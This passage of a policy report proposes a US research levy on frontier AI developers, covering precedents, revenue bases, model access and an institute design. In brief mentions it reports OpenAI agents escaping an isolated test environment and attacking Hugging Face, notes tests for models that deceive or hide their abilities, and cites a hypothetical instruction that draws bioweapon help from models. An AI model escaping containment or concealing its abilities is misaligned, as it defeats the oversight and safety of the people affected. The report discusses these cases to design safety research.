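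*Comparative Effectiveness of Aspirin Dosing in Cardiovascular Disease* (Jones et al., 2021) reported that about 7.3% of patients on the low dose died or went to hospital with a heart attack or stroke, compared with 7.5% on the high dose. Serious bleeding was equally rare in both groups. But about 42% of the high-dose group switched to a different dose during the trial, compared with 7% of the low-dose group, so the trial can't rule out a modest difference between people who stay on each dose.

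Most of the patients were already taking the low dose of aspirin before they joined the trial, so there was little practice to change. Aspirin use after the trial is also hard to track, because people can buy it without a prescription. A standard benefit-cost calculation might therefore show almost no benefit from the trial.

That would be unfair, because nobody knew the answer in advance. Suppose there had been a 10% chance that the high dose would prevent one heart attack, stroke or death a year for every 200 patients, and that a million patients would have switched to it if the trial had shown this. Switching would have prevented 5,000 of these events a year, so the expected benefit of running the trial would have been 500 prevented a year. Counting only the first year, the trial would have cost about $36,000 per event prevented. Economists call this the value of information, and Cu wants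 the Australian corporations to calculate it alongside their usual ratios.

There is little evidence on PCORI's wider effect on medical care. PCORI may have changed how researchers work, but patients benefit only if doctors change what they do. CGIAR's *ROI Brief*, from an international network of farm research centres, explains that an evaluator needs good data on costs, on the effects of an innovation and on how many people use it. PCORI has the cost data, and its trials provide data on effects. It could measure use by choosing 50 finished studies at random and checking treatment records from before and after each one.

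### What the gambling levy can show so far

It is too early to say whether the British gambling levy has reduced harm, since its main research centre opened only in May 2026.

A later fall in gambling harm will be hard to interpret, because the new bodies took charge of prevention and treatment in April 2026, the same month that tax on online casino games almost doubled. Either change could lead people to gamble less. If more people ask for help, that could mean that harm is growing or that more people know where to go.

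The government could still learn about the effects of prevention programmes by introducing them in stages. If 50 local areas started a programme this year and 50 similar areas started a year later, the difference in outcomes between the two groups during the first year would be a fair estimate of its effect. Research is harder to test this way because anyone in the country can read the results.

### When success means that nothing happened

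This problem is worse for AI safety research. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 1% a year, and research lowers it to 0.9%. The chance of ten years without a disaster rises from 90.4% to 91.4%, so a decade without one would be almost no evidence of whether the research had worked.

A benefit-cost ratio would mostly reflect the evaluator's guess about how much the research lowers the risk of a disaster, because nobody can measure such small changes in risk. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, lowering the yearly risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $1 billion a year, or ten times the cost of a $100 million research programme. If the research lowers the risk by only 0.01 points, it just breaks even.

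Protection against harm is easier to value when the harm happens fairly often. The Australian corporations could credit some disease research with large savings because horse flu broke out and a test developed for bird flu helped vets diagnose it earlier. A research body could use similar methods to judge research on common AI failures, such as chatbots that help fraudsters. For rarer dangers, it has to measure things that should make a disaster less likely.

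One could count the safety tests that an AI research body publishes and others adopt. GRI did useful work of this kind, including a method for testing whether water heaters might ignite vapour from fuel stored nearby, and its designs for furnace vents became part of the national gas code. Bournakis left some test methods out of his valuation because they were hard to price. A benefit-cost ratio could easily leave out an AI research body's best work for the same reason.

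But developers might adopt a test because it is easy to pass. They might also train their models on the test questions, so that scores improve while behaviour elsewhere stays the same. The research body should keep some questions secret and check whether models that do well on the test also cause fewer problems in use. Counting tests would encourage it to publish many small ones. The standard for what gets counted can also loosen, as seems to have happened at GRI, which claimed 132 commercial results from its first decade and a half, then 133 from its last five years, when it was shrinking. The later list included handbooks and reports.

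Another measure is how many serious flaws researchers find in AI models and how many of these the developers fix. The number found can rise because researchers are searching harder or because models are getting worse. A developer may also block one example of a flaw without fixing its cause, so researchers should try new versions of the same attack after each fix.

Estimating how many flaws remain would also help. Suppose two teams search a model separately. One finds 40 flaws, the other finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 30% of the first team's flaws. If it was equally likely to find any flaw, it found about 30% of all the flaws, which puts the total at about 100. The teams have found 58 between them, leaving about 42. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the easy ones.

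A research body could also check whether several competing developers use its methods. Such adoption is better evidence than one company's praise, particularly if the method costs the developers money. Companies might still choose the cheapest method, or use it on one minor product and mention it in every safety report, so an auditor would need to know which models it covers and how those models behave without it. If the developers would have invented the same method six months later, the levy should be credited only with the extra safety during those six months.

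Finally, other researchers can repeat the studies. They will probably pick cheap and simple ones if left to choose, so the research body should choose which ones at random. Suppose it pays for repeats of 20 out of 200 studies, and 12 give the same result as the original. The success rate is 60%, but with so few repeats the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. A failed repeat doesn't always mean that the original was wrong, since the developer may have changed the model since then. Even a result that holds up every time may be useless if it concerns a model that nobody uses any more.

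## How frontier AI differs from industries that pay research levies

Frontier developers are fewer and larger than most levy payers, and outsiders can't study their newest products without permission. These and other differences limit how much a legislature can learn from levies on farming, health insurance, gas and gambling. Some weaken the case for a levy on AI developers, but more affect how it should work.

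### A handful of payers

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of frontier developers in the United States at five to ten. A government could invoice each of them and audit them all every year, which would be impractical with thousands of farms.

The drawback is that the research body depends much more on each payer. If 20,000 farms share a $100 million levy equally and one goes bankrupt, the research body loses $5,000. If five developers share it and one fails, the research body loses $20 million. A developer that owes $20 million a year also has a good reason to hire lobbyists, whereas a farmer who owes $5,000 probably doesn't.

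Having many small payers doesn't give a levy much protection, since British potato growers voted theirs out. A legislature can prepare for the loss of one developer by letting the research body keep a year's spending in reserve. Political pressure is harder to deal with, but it justifies fixing the rate in law and keeping the research body out of ministers' control rather than having no levy.

A small group can also reach a voluntary agreement more easily, which weakens the case for compulsion. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them.

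METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that the agreement had limits. Any of the four companies could have withdrawn before approving the release of its information, without the public finding out. METR set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions because it needed good relations with the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main conclusions.

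Four rivals can therefore cooperate, at least while each of them is free to leave. Pooling their money as well might breach competition law, which is partly why Koivula and Tlaie wanted an independent nonprofit to run the voluntary fund they proposed. A levy mostly avoids the problem, because the legislature decides what each company pays.

### Research that helps payers and research that restricts them

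Wheat growers who pay for research hope to get better wheat, while gambling companies that pay for it may get tighter rules on their most profitable games. AI safety research could improve AI companies' products or lead to tighter rules on them, depending on the project.

If a levy funded a method that stops AI agents from deleting customers' files by mistake, developers would gain because cautious businesses would buy more of their products. But if it funded a study showing that a new model helps criminals hack hospitals, the developer might have to delay the launch. A three-month delay to a model that would earn $1 billion a month would postpone $3 billion of revenue, many times what the company would pay in levy.

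Research to prevent catastrophes is in between, because a catastrophe would hurt the developer too. But a company can't lose more than it is worth. For example, a developer worth $1 trillion might cause a disaster that does $5 trillion of damage. A $20 million project that lowers the chance of that disaster by 0.001 percentage points would be worth $50 million to society but only $10 million to the developer's shareholders, so the developer would turn it down.

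No single levy is a good model for all this work:

| AI research | Who gains most | Closest precedent | Suitable role for developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making AI products more reliable | Developers and their customers | Farm levies | Voting on priorities |
| Comparing the safety methods that different developers use | The public and whichever developers come out well | PCORI | Giving technical advice |
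| Measuring dangerous abilities and checking developers' claims | People outside the industry | Gambling levy | Supplying models and data |

Developers already have good reasons to pay for work on reliability, so a levy should mostly fund the other two kinds of research. The gambling levy and PCORI are better guides to funding those than farming levies are. The case for a compulsory levy is also stronger for those kinds, because few companies will volunteer to pay for research that might restrict them.

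It also makes the best evidence on levies less relevant than it looks. The high returns that Australian farm corporations report come largely from projects that made farmers richer. The gambling levy is the closest match for research on dangerous abilities, but it is too new to have shown any results.

### Getting access to the models

An outsider who wants to study an unreleased AI model has to ask the company that made it, whereas a plant breeder can grow wheat without asking farmers for permission and researchers can buy aspirin at a pharmacy.

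*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, a researcher can only give the model instructions and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets the researcher examine all the model's internal calculations and retrain it.

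Outsiders often get only black-box access, and only for days. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people, and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that access still depends on what developers choose to allow.

Testing a finished model for longer wouldn't be enough. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release couldn't have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

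Developers began offering deeper access that autumn. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received office space, company computers and access to internal systems. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, but the company can redact some material, such as customer data and details of how its models are built.

Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions, but it reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but readers have to take much of the argument on trust.

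In September, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". In November, the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the terms were narrower than many researchers had expected. One researcher complained that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal messages, and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees.

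Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of the arrangement. OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unflattering. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can, however, tell readers when a restriction has affected its conclusions. OpenAI expects to deepen these arrangements over time.

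A levy wouldn't remove these restrictions. METR gets free computing credits from the major AI companies but no money, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* Its funding comes mainly from philanthropists. METR still had to be careful with the companies because they could end its access. A levy-funded institute would have the same problem, even with a secure income.

This is the most serious objection to relying on a levy alone, and the best reply is to include a right of access in the same law. Once the research body approved a project, developers would have to provide the necessary models, records and interviews. A bill in Massachusetts would similarly give auditors advance access to models and the power to question companies.

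Developers could reasonably worry that a researcher with deep access might reveal trade secrets or find a way around a safety filter that criminals could copy. Charnock and colleagues suggest letting researchers run tests through a controlled connection, so that they never hold a copy of the model. Companies could also use temporary accounts and log everything visitors do. These precautions take staff time, and some of the more advanced privacy tools still work poorly with large models, so it makes sense to reserve the deepest access for projects that need it.

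### Shortages of people and computing power

METR's experience shows that extra money can achieve little when suitable staff are scarce. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR had about 35 employees and couldn't hire enough researchers despite advertising salaries of up to $503,000. It then obtained commitments of about $71 million over six months. METR's chief executive described the problem as a lack of talent rather than money.

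The same shortage may hold back independent auditing. Irwin (2026) reports in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that too few people have the skills to staff a strong system like the one in the Massachusetts bill, and that training more may take longer than many people realise.

At METR's top salary, $50 million would pay for about 100 researchers, but hiring them away from other AI safety work would add little research and raise salaries in the field.

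Independent bodies also have trouble matching the shares that developers give their staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sensibly argues that evaluators shouldn't own part of the company they are assessing. But Koivula and Tlaie point out that people who leave a developer often can't sell their shares immediately. An institute that hires them has to keep them away from their former employer's models for a while, though they know those models best.

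A large levy might therefore buy little extra research in its first year or two. This weakens the case for raising a lot of money at once and favors a steady levy that starts small and pays for doctoral students and for retraining people from related fields such as computer security. Steady funding matters because universities can't promise five years of training if the money comes from a donation that might stop next year.

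Money can do more to relieve the shortage of computing power. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four graphics processors (the chips that run most AI models) at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting computers. Companies produced almost 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such models, found none from universities.

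If renting a processor costs $3 an hour, $10 million rents about 380 for a year. That could give 19 research teams 20 processors each, five times what the typical academic had. The money wouldn't let anyone train a frontier model, but many useful experiments need far less computing power.

The US government already runs a pilot programme, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. A levy could fund its expansion for safety work instead of paying for something new. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* that papers using more computing power tended to receive more citations. Well-known researchers probably find it easier to get both, so this doesn't prove that the extra power made the research better.

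### A slow levy and a fast technology

Levies have usually taken years to produce research. Australian farm levies developed too gradually for us to measure how long they took, but we can compare the time the others took with the pace of AI.

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete on their own, where length is the time the tasks take people. METR estimates that this length doubled about every seven months over six years, according to Business Standard. The last column shows how much it would grow at that rate.

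| Levy | From | To | Time | Growth in the length of AI tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US gas surcharge | Regulator's offer, 1977 | First programme approved, 1978 | About 1 year | 3 times |
| PCORI fee | Act of Congress, 2010 | First grants, 2012 | About 2 years | 11 times |
| British gambling levy | Government announcement, April 2023 | Main research centre opened, May 2026 | About 3 years | 35 times |
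| PCORI fee | Act of Congress, 2010 | First study completed, 2016 | About 6 years | 1,250 times |

The gambling figure would be much worse if we counted from the Gambling Act of 2005. The growth figures are only a projection, and a system that can do tasks 35 times as long isn't necessarily 35 times as dangerous. But an AI system that could do an hour's work when a legislature passed a levy might be able to do 11 hours' work by the time the levy funds its first grants.

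Progress may now be faster than this. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's estimate that AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) indicates that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

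The speed of AI development weakens the case for using a levy to respond to urgent dangers. If a government thinks the next two years are critical, it should spend general tax revenue now. Philanthropists can also move quickly, as Coefficient Giving did in August 2026.

But a government can act now and still create a levy. It could lend the research body its first year's budget and recover the loan from the first levy payments. It could also give the money to an existing research funder to avoid a start as slow as PCORI's. Part of the budget could go to six-month grants, with topics reviewed twice a year.

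Some research will still be useful after several generations of models. A better test for whether a model is hiding its abilities might need adapting for each new model, but researchers wouldn't have to start from nothing. A five-year study of one chatbot's behaviour would be a poor use of the money, because nobody would be using that chatbot by the end.

### Charging sales or charging development

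Unlike a wheat farm, which can't move abroad to avoid a levy, an AI developer can train its models in another country and can often arrange to report its profits there too. Whether this matters depends on what the levy is charged on.

If a country charged 10% of what developers spend on training models within its borders, a developer that spends $20 billion a year there would owe $2 billion, and might well build its next data centre elsewhere. A levy of 0.1% on sales to the country's customers would give the developer no reason to move. If it sold $10 billion of AI services there, it would owe $10 million wherever it trained its models, and could avoid the levy only by giving up those customers.

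A charge on development is also hard to calculate. Ball and Ramakrishnan list questions that a law based on computing power would have to answer, such as whether to count a training run that failed halfway, or the computing power that one model used to produce training data for another. Companies could exploit uncertainty about the answers to stay just below a legal threshold.

Technical thresholds can become outdated as well. In late 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that improved its answers by using more computing power after a customer asked a question. A legal threshold based only on the computing power used in training would have missed much of what made o1 capable. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate large developers as companies, perhaps those that spend more than a certain amount a year on AI research or computing power.

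A levy could use worldwide spending to decide which companies have to pay, and local sales to decide how much. Moving a laboratory abroad wouldn't change either figure.

A developer might keep its strongest model for its own researchers, and some of the worst risks may arise during this internal use. A levy on sales would raise nothing directly from that model, while a levy on development would. But running such models takes a great deal of money, and as long as the company gets some of it by selling other AI services, a sales levy can still charge those sales.

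A levy is harder to apply to open-weight models. The developer publishes the numbers that make up the model, and anyone can download and run it. A foreign company that gives its model away has no sales to charge. A government could instead charge the businesses that host the model for paying customers. At 0.1%, a host that earned $200 million from hosting it would owe $200,000, but a bank that ran the same model on its own computers would owe nothing.

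Few customers would switch to an open-weight model to avoid such a small charge, so the main problem is fairness. Companies that sell their models would pay for research into the risks of models that others give away. A legislature may have to accept this, much as wheat growers accept that foreign farmers can read the research their levies fund.

Researchers can examine open-weight models in full without asking the developer. This makes the models some of the best material for levy-funded research, even though the companies that release them are the hardest to charge. Results from these models may not apply to stronger ones that developers keep private, so researchers would still need access to both.

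### Safety research that makes AI more capable

Understanding an AI model better can help its developer make it safer or more powerful. For example, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will analyse models during training under its agreement with OpenAI, for debugging as well as alignment (making models act as intended). Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

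AI companies would provide the money for such research under a levy, which weakens any objection that the levy subsidises them. If five developers each paid $20 million and the research saved each of them $5 million in failed training runs, each would still be $15 million worse off. Matching the levy with taxpayers' money would make it a real subsidy, which is a good reason not to copy Australia's farm system for this kind of work. The levy could also favour one developer over the others if only that developer could use the results.

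A more serious worry is that the research could speed up AI development. If a new method cuts the time to train a model from ten months to nine, everyone preparing for that model loses a month. Publishing the method would give the same advantage to developers that never paid the levy.

Even measuring AI can have this effect. METR created its chart of task lengths to help the public and policymakers understand progress, but according to The Indian Express, OpenAI and Anthropic have competed to beat each other's scores. AI companies might also compete on a levy-funded test of how well models can do scientific research.

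A rule against funding anything that could improve a product would exclude too much, including most research on how models work. Reviewers could instead favor projects that would do a lot to reduce the danger from developers' existing models and little to help them build stronger ones. A method for detecting when a model is lying to its users might meet both criteria, but a method that mainly makes training cheaper would not, and developers would have every reason to pay for that without a levy.

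Reviewers will sometimes guess wrong, because researchers can't always tell how others will use their work. The research body could reduce the damage by sharing the most sensitive results only with developers, government testing institutes and approved researchers. It should restrict results rarely and let people outside the industry decide when to do so. Otherwise developers could withhold embarrassing findings by claiming they are too sensitive to publish.

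## A worked design for a levy on frontier AI developers

Suppose Congress made frontier developers pay a total of $100 million a year for independent safety research. It would divide the levy in proportion to what each developer earned from selling AI to American customers, and give the money to a nonprofit institute with a legal right to study the developers' models. No such bill appears to be before Congress, and any amount given without a source is an assumption.

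### What to charge

Congress could charge the levy on revenue, the computing power used for training, the tokens that models process, or capital spending on things like data centres.

| Base | Where the figures come from | Easiest way to avoid the charge | What happens when prices fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI revenue | Company accounts | Describe AI sales as ordinary software | The charge on each sale falls too |
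| Training computation | Developers' and cloud companies' records | Train abroad, or stay just below a threshold | A fixed charge becomes a larger share of the cost of training |
| Tokens | Customers' bills and cloud companies' logs | Under-report tokens, or run models on private computers | A fixed charge becomes a larger share of the price |
| Capital spending | Company accounts | Rent computers instead of buying them | Cheaper chips reduce the charge for the same computing power |

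Revenue has the best records, but companies don't all calculate it the same way. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) reports that investors put OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) at $70 billion when it was about $50 billion, because they had applied Anthropic's method to OpenAI. A levy should therefore use the revenue a company earned in a stated period, and the law should specify how to count sales through partners. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a developer's model and the cloud company keeps $20, the developer could report either $100 or $80.

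Mixed businesses are a bigger problem. If an office software package costs $20 a month without AI and $30 with it, the AI revenue is $10. But if the company stops selling the cheaper version, officials have nothing to compare the price with. Faivre and Cen suggest using companies' marketing to decide what counts as AI. The law could count a fixed share, perhaps a third, of the price of any package advertised as AI as AI revenue, so a company could avoid the charge only by giving up the advertising.

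A charge on training has a similar problem with definitions. The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act sensibly counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. But a developer that trained an equally powerful model with half the computation would pay half as much, although the model would be just as dangerous.

Tokens are harder to check. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes that cloud companies use their own logs to check developers' token counts. If that didn't work, officials would charge a standard amount for each type of model, and as a last resort auditors would examine the developer's systems. The paper acknowledges that the first two methods aren't ready yet. One difficulty is that outsiders can't count the hidden tokens some models produce while they reason.

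Their tax would be a percentage of the customer's bill, so it would work much like a levy on revenue. But it would exempt AI that businesses buy to produce something else. A research levy with this exemption would miss much of Anthropic's revenue, because Anthropic sells largely to businesses.

Economists have good reason to want such exemptions when taxes are large. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, distinguish taxes on AI services that people consume from taxes on investment in productive equipment. Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, warns that taxing computing power would reduce economic output. ITIF, an American think tank, adds in *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026) that taxes on tokens and computing power would hurt small firms most. These objections have little force against a 0.1% levy on revenue, since a small firm that spent $50,000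 a year on AI would pay at most about $50 more.

The best base also depends on what the charge is for. Faivre and Cen explain that a tax meant to discourage an activity should fall as directly as possible on that activity, while a tax to fund oversight can use a broader measure such as revenue. A government that wanted developers to train fewer dangerous models might therefore tax training computation, but revenue is the better base for a levy that funds research.

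### What different charges would raise

Under the UK government's gambling levy, online operators pay 1.1% and research gets a fifth of that, or 0.22%. The table applies rates of 0.22% and 0.1% to the worldwide revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Revenue | Amount | Levy at 0.22% | Levy at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.59 billion | $10 million | $4.6 million |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026, scaled up to a year | $67.8 billion | $149 million | $68 million |
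| OpenAI, annualised, September 2026 | About $50 billion | $110 million | $50 million |
| Both companies, using the two 2026 figures | About $118 billion | $259 million | $118 million |
| Both companies, if Anthropic reaches $100 billion | About $150 billion | $330 million | $150 million |

The figure for Anthropic's 2025 revenue comes from Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026), and its quarterly revenue figures come from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Both articles describe the company's stock market filing. The $100 billion forecast comes from Gulf News' *Anthropic races towards $100 billion revenue pace as potential November IPO approaches* (2026). The 2026 figures are unaudited, and OpenAI's figure comes from press reports rather than a public filing.

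The British rate is only a reference point, since ministers chose it for gambling. More importantly, the table shows how quickly the base can change. If a levy in 2026 had used the previous year's revenue, as the gambling levy does, Anthropic would have paid 0.1% of $4.59 billion, although its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company returned to an operating loss that quarter, so a levy on profit could have raised nothing from it.

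A levy on capital spending would raise more. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the planned 2026 capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720 billion to $740 billion. At the 0.05% rate that Koivula and Tlaie suggested for their voluntary fund, the four companies would pay a total of $360 million to $370 million, including $110 million from Amazon. But Koivula and Tlaie meant to count only spending on general-purpose AI, and much of this spending is on other things, such as ordinary cloud services.

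The charge would also miss developers that rent their computers. When Amazon builds a data centre for Anthropic to use, the capital spending is Amazon's. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, almost all for computing, including deals with Amazon and Google.

Capital spending can be erratic as well. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest data centre companies could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, on which a levy at the same rate would raise about $582 million. In October 2026 Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion because suppliers were late, which would have reduced a research body's income by $2.5 million for a reason unrelated to AI safety.

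### How much researchers could use

A better way to set the levy is to start with the research. The following budget shows what $100 million a year might buy:

| Use | Assumed cost | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| 200 researchers | $250,000 each, including overheads | $50 million |
| 150 doctoral students | $100,000 each | $15 million |
| 760 rented processors | $3 an hour each | $20 million |
| Secure connections to developers' models | | $5 million |
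| Repeating and evaluating finished studies | | $5 million |
| Running the institute | | $5 million |

This would pay for almost six times as many researchers as METR has employees. It would also be ten times the $10 million maximum that Faivre and Cen say Congress provided for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in fiscal 2026.

At the gambling rate, the same mix of spending would require about 520 researchers. Finding that many would be very hard without taking them from existing safety work. The $100 million budget is already ambitious, so the institute should take four years to reach it:

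| Year | Levy | New research and running costs | Reserve at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 million | $25 million | $25 million |
| 2 | $75 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| 3 | $100 million | $75 million | $75 million |
| 4 onwards | $100 million | $100 million | $75 million |

When the institute awarded a three-year grant, it would set aside the whole cost at once, so the researchers could finish even if Congress later abolished the levy. The reserve would contain only money that the institute hadn't promised to anyone. If the reserve rose above $100 million, the next year's levy would fall by the excess.

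Fixing the total in dollars keeps the institute's funding steady even if the industry grows rapidly. If AI sales quadrupled from $100 billion to $400 billion, the rate would fall from 0.1% to 0.025% and the levy would still raise $100 million. Congress could raise the total if the institute was turning away excellent proposals.

The law should also cap the rate, perhaps at 0.2%, in case sales collapse. If sales fell to $40 billion, the levy could raise only $80 million a year, and the reserve could cover the annual shortfall of $20 million for almost four years.

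### Who pays and who collects

The levy would cover any company that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold New York uses, or that spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and computing. The spending test would catch developers that found ways to build powerful models with less training. The law would treat companies under common ownership as one, so a developer couldn't avoid the levy by splitting itself up. It would exempt universities.

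Each company would pay nothing on its first $500 million of American AI sales. This allowance is better than a $500 million threshold above which the levy applies to all sales. At a rate of 0.1%, a company that went $1 over the threshold would owe $500,000, but with the allowance it would owe a tenth of a cent.

The Internal Revenue Service would collect the levy every three months. Developers would report their American AI sales for the quarter, and the agency would divide a quarter of the year's levy among them in proportion to their sales after allowances. Suppose our example developer earns $30 billion of its $50 billion a year from American customers, and all developers together have $100 billion a year of American sales after allowances. If we ignore its own small allowance, the developer would pay 30% of the levy, or $15 million in the first year and $30 million a year from the third.

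Quarterly billing also divides the cost more fairly than billing based on the previous year. If one developer grows from $5 billion to $50 billion in a year while another grows from $20 billion to $50 billion, the second would pay 80% of their combined bill based on the previous year's figures, although the two are now the same size.

Fixing the levy's total gives developers a reason to watch each other. If one hides $10 billion of AI sales, its rivals have to pay more, so they may notice and complain. With a fixed rate, they would lose nothing and have less reason to care. The tax agency should publish each company's AI sales to make underreporting easier to spot.

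A smaller country would need a simpler system. If its residents bought $5 billion of AI services a year, a 0.1% levy would raise only $5 million. That could support some useful university research, but setting up a new institute would use too much of it.

### Who receives the money

Three kinds of organisation could plausibly run the research programme:

| Recipient | Main advantage | Main weakness |
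|---|---|---|
| A nonprofit institute similar to PCORI | Ministers can't easily cut or reorganise it | It has to hire staff and write rules before it can award grants |
| A research council, such as UK Research and Innovation | It already has reviewers and grant procedures | It may have little experience of getting access to companies' models |
| A government AI institute, such as CAISI | It already tests models and can handle secret information | A new administration can change its priorities |

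There is a strong case for having government institutes test models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that, with only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private testing industry from scratch. But it also examined a compulsory testing plan that would let developers release a model if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would be weak if CAISI lacked the staff to test on time.

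That makes it tempting to spend the levy on CAISI's inspections, which would soon turn a research levy into an inspection fee. Congress should pay for compulsory testing separately.

A nonprofit institute seems the best choice for the United States because the research will sometimes embarrass both developers and the government that promotes them. To avoid PCORI's slow start, the institute could pay an existing research funder to review proposals for the first two years. It could also give CAISI up to 10% of its budget for research that requires secret information. In Britain, where UK Research and Innovation already spends the research share of the gambling levy, a research council would probably be quicker.

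### The board and its grants

The Comptroller General would appoint the institute's board, as with PCORI. The board could have eleven members: five AI or computer security researchers, three people from organisations that AI failures could harm (such as hospitals), two representatives of the public, and one person who has run a research funder. Members would have to sell any shares in the companies paying the levy.

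Developers would have no seats on the institute's board. Even two of the eleven seats would let them see which dangerous abilities the institute planned to test for, and they could prepare their models in advance. Developers could give technical advice through a separate panel that didn't see unpublished test plans.

Independent scientists would judge proposals on how much they could reduce the danger from AI, whether the method was sound, and whether a developer would probably fund the work anyway. They would mark down projects that would mainly help developers build more powerful models. About a quarter of the money would go to six-month grants decided within eight weeks, and most of the rest to projects lasting two or three years.

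The institute could hire former employees of developers but would bar them from studying their old company for two years. Koivula and Tlaie also recommend rotating assessors who work with a single company, so that neither side becomes too comfortable. A researcher who had tested one developer's models for three years would move to another's.

### Access, publication and dangerous findings

Once the board approved a project, the developer would have 30 days to provide the models, records and interviews the project needed. Researchers would normally use a controlled connection. A technical arbitrator would settle disputes within two weeks. A developer that still refused after that would pay $100,000 a day.

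The developer would also have to supply, at cost, the computing power to run its own model. If the tests cost the developer $4 million to run but $10 million at its normal prices, the institute would pay $4 million. The institute would rent computers elsewhere for experiments on open-weight models.

Researchers would send a draft to the developer 30 days before publication. The developer could ask the institute to remove trade secrets, customers' data or details that would help an attacker, but it couldn't object to a finding for being embarrassing. New York's act lets developers make their own redactions in the safety documents they publish, provided that they describe and justify each one and keep the original for five years. The levy law could copy those requirements but let the institute decide what to remove.

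Koivula and Tlaie want assessors to have a protected way to report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate. Both would be useful here, since a developer might, for example, slow a researcher's connection after seeing an unfavourable draft.

Some findings would be too dangerous to publish immediately. Suppose a researcher discovers an instruction that makes several companies' models explain how to produce a biological weapon. The researcher would tell the institute, the affected developers and CAISI within 24 hours. The developers would have 90 days to fix the problem, and the institute would then publish as much as it safely could.

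If a full account would still be dangerous after 90 days, a panel from outside the industry could withhold part of it and review that decision every six months. The institute would publish the number of withheld findings and the general reason for each, so the public would know how often the panel withholds results.

### When to review the levy

An outside team would evaluate the institute in year four, when it reached its full budget. The team would choose finished studies at random, repeat some of them, and check whether developers had used the results. It would also compare developers' own safety spending with the figures they had reported for the year before the levy.

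Congress would vote in year seven on whether to continue the levy after year ten. If it voted no, the institute could use the reserve to pay the staff overseeing the last studies. Changing the research topics often would be a better way to keep up with such a fast-moving technology than a four-year sunset, which could end the levy just as the institute reached its full budget.

### How the levy could fail

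The institute should publish the figures needed to spot the following problems:

| Failure | Early sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Developers cut their own public research | Their reported safety spending falls after the levy starts | Move grants to work that developers would never fund, and set a minimum for their own research |
| Developers hide AI revenue | A company's AI sales fall while its customers use more AI | Audit the company and raise the fixed share for software packages |
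| The institute takes staff from other safety groups | Most new employees come from those groups, and salaries rise quickly | Pause growth and train more doctoral students |
| Developers delay access | Projects typically wait more than 30 days | Publish delays by company and increase the daily penalty |
| Results arrive too late | Most finished studies concern models that nobody uses any more | Award more short grants and favour methods that work on new models |
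| Unfavourable results disappear | Studies end without a report, or redactions become common | Register every study before it starts and publish a summary of each |
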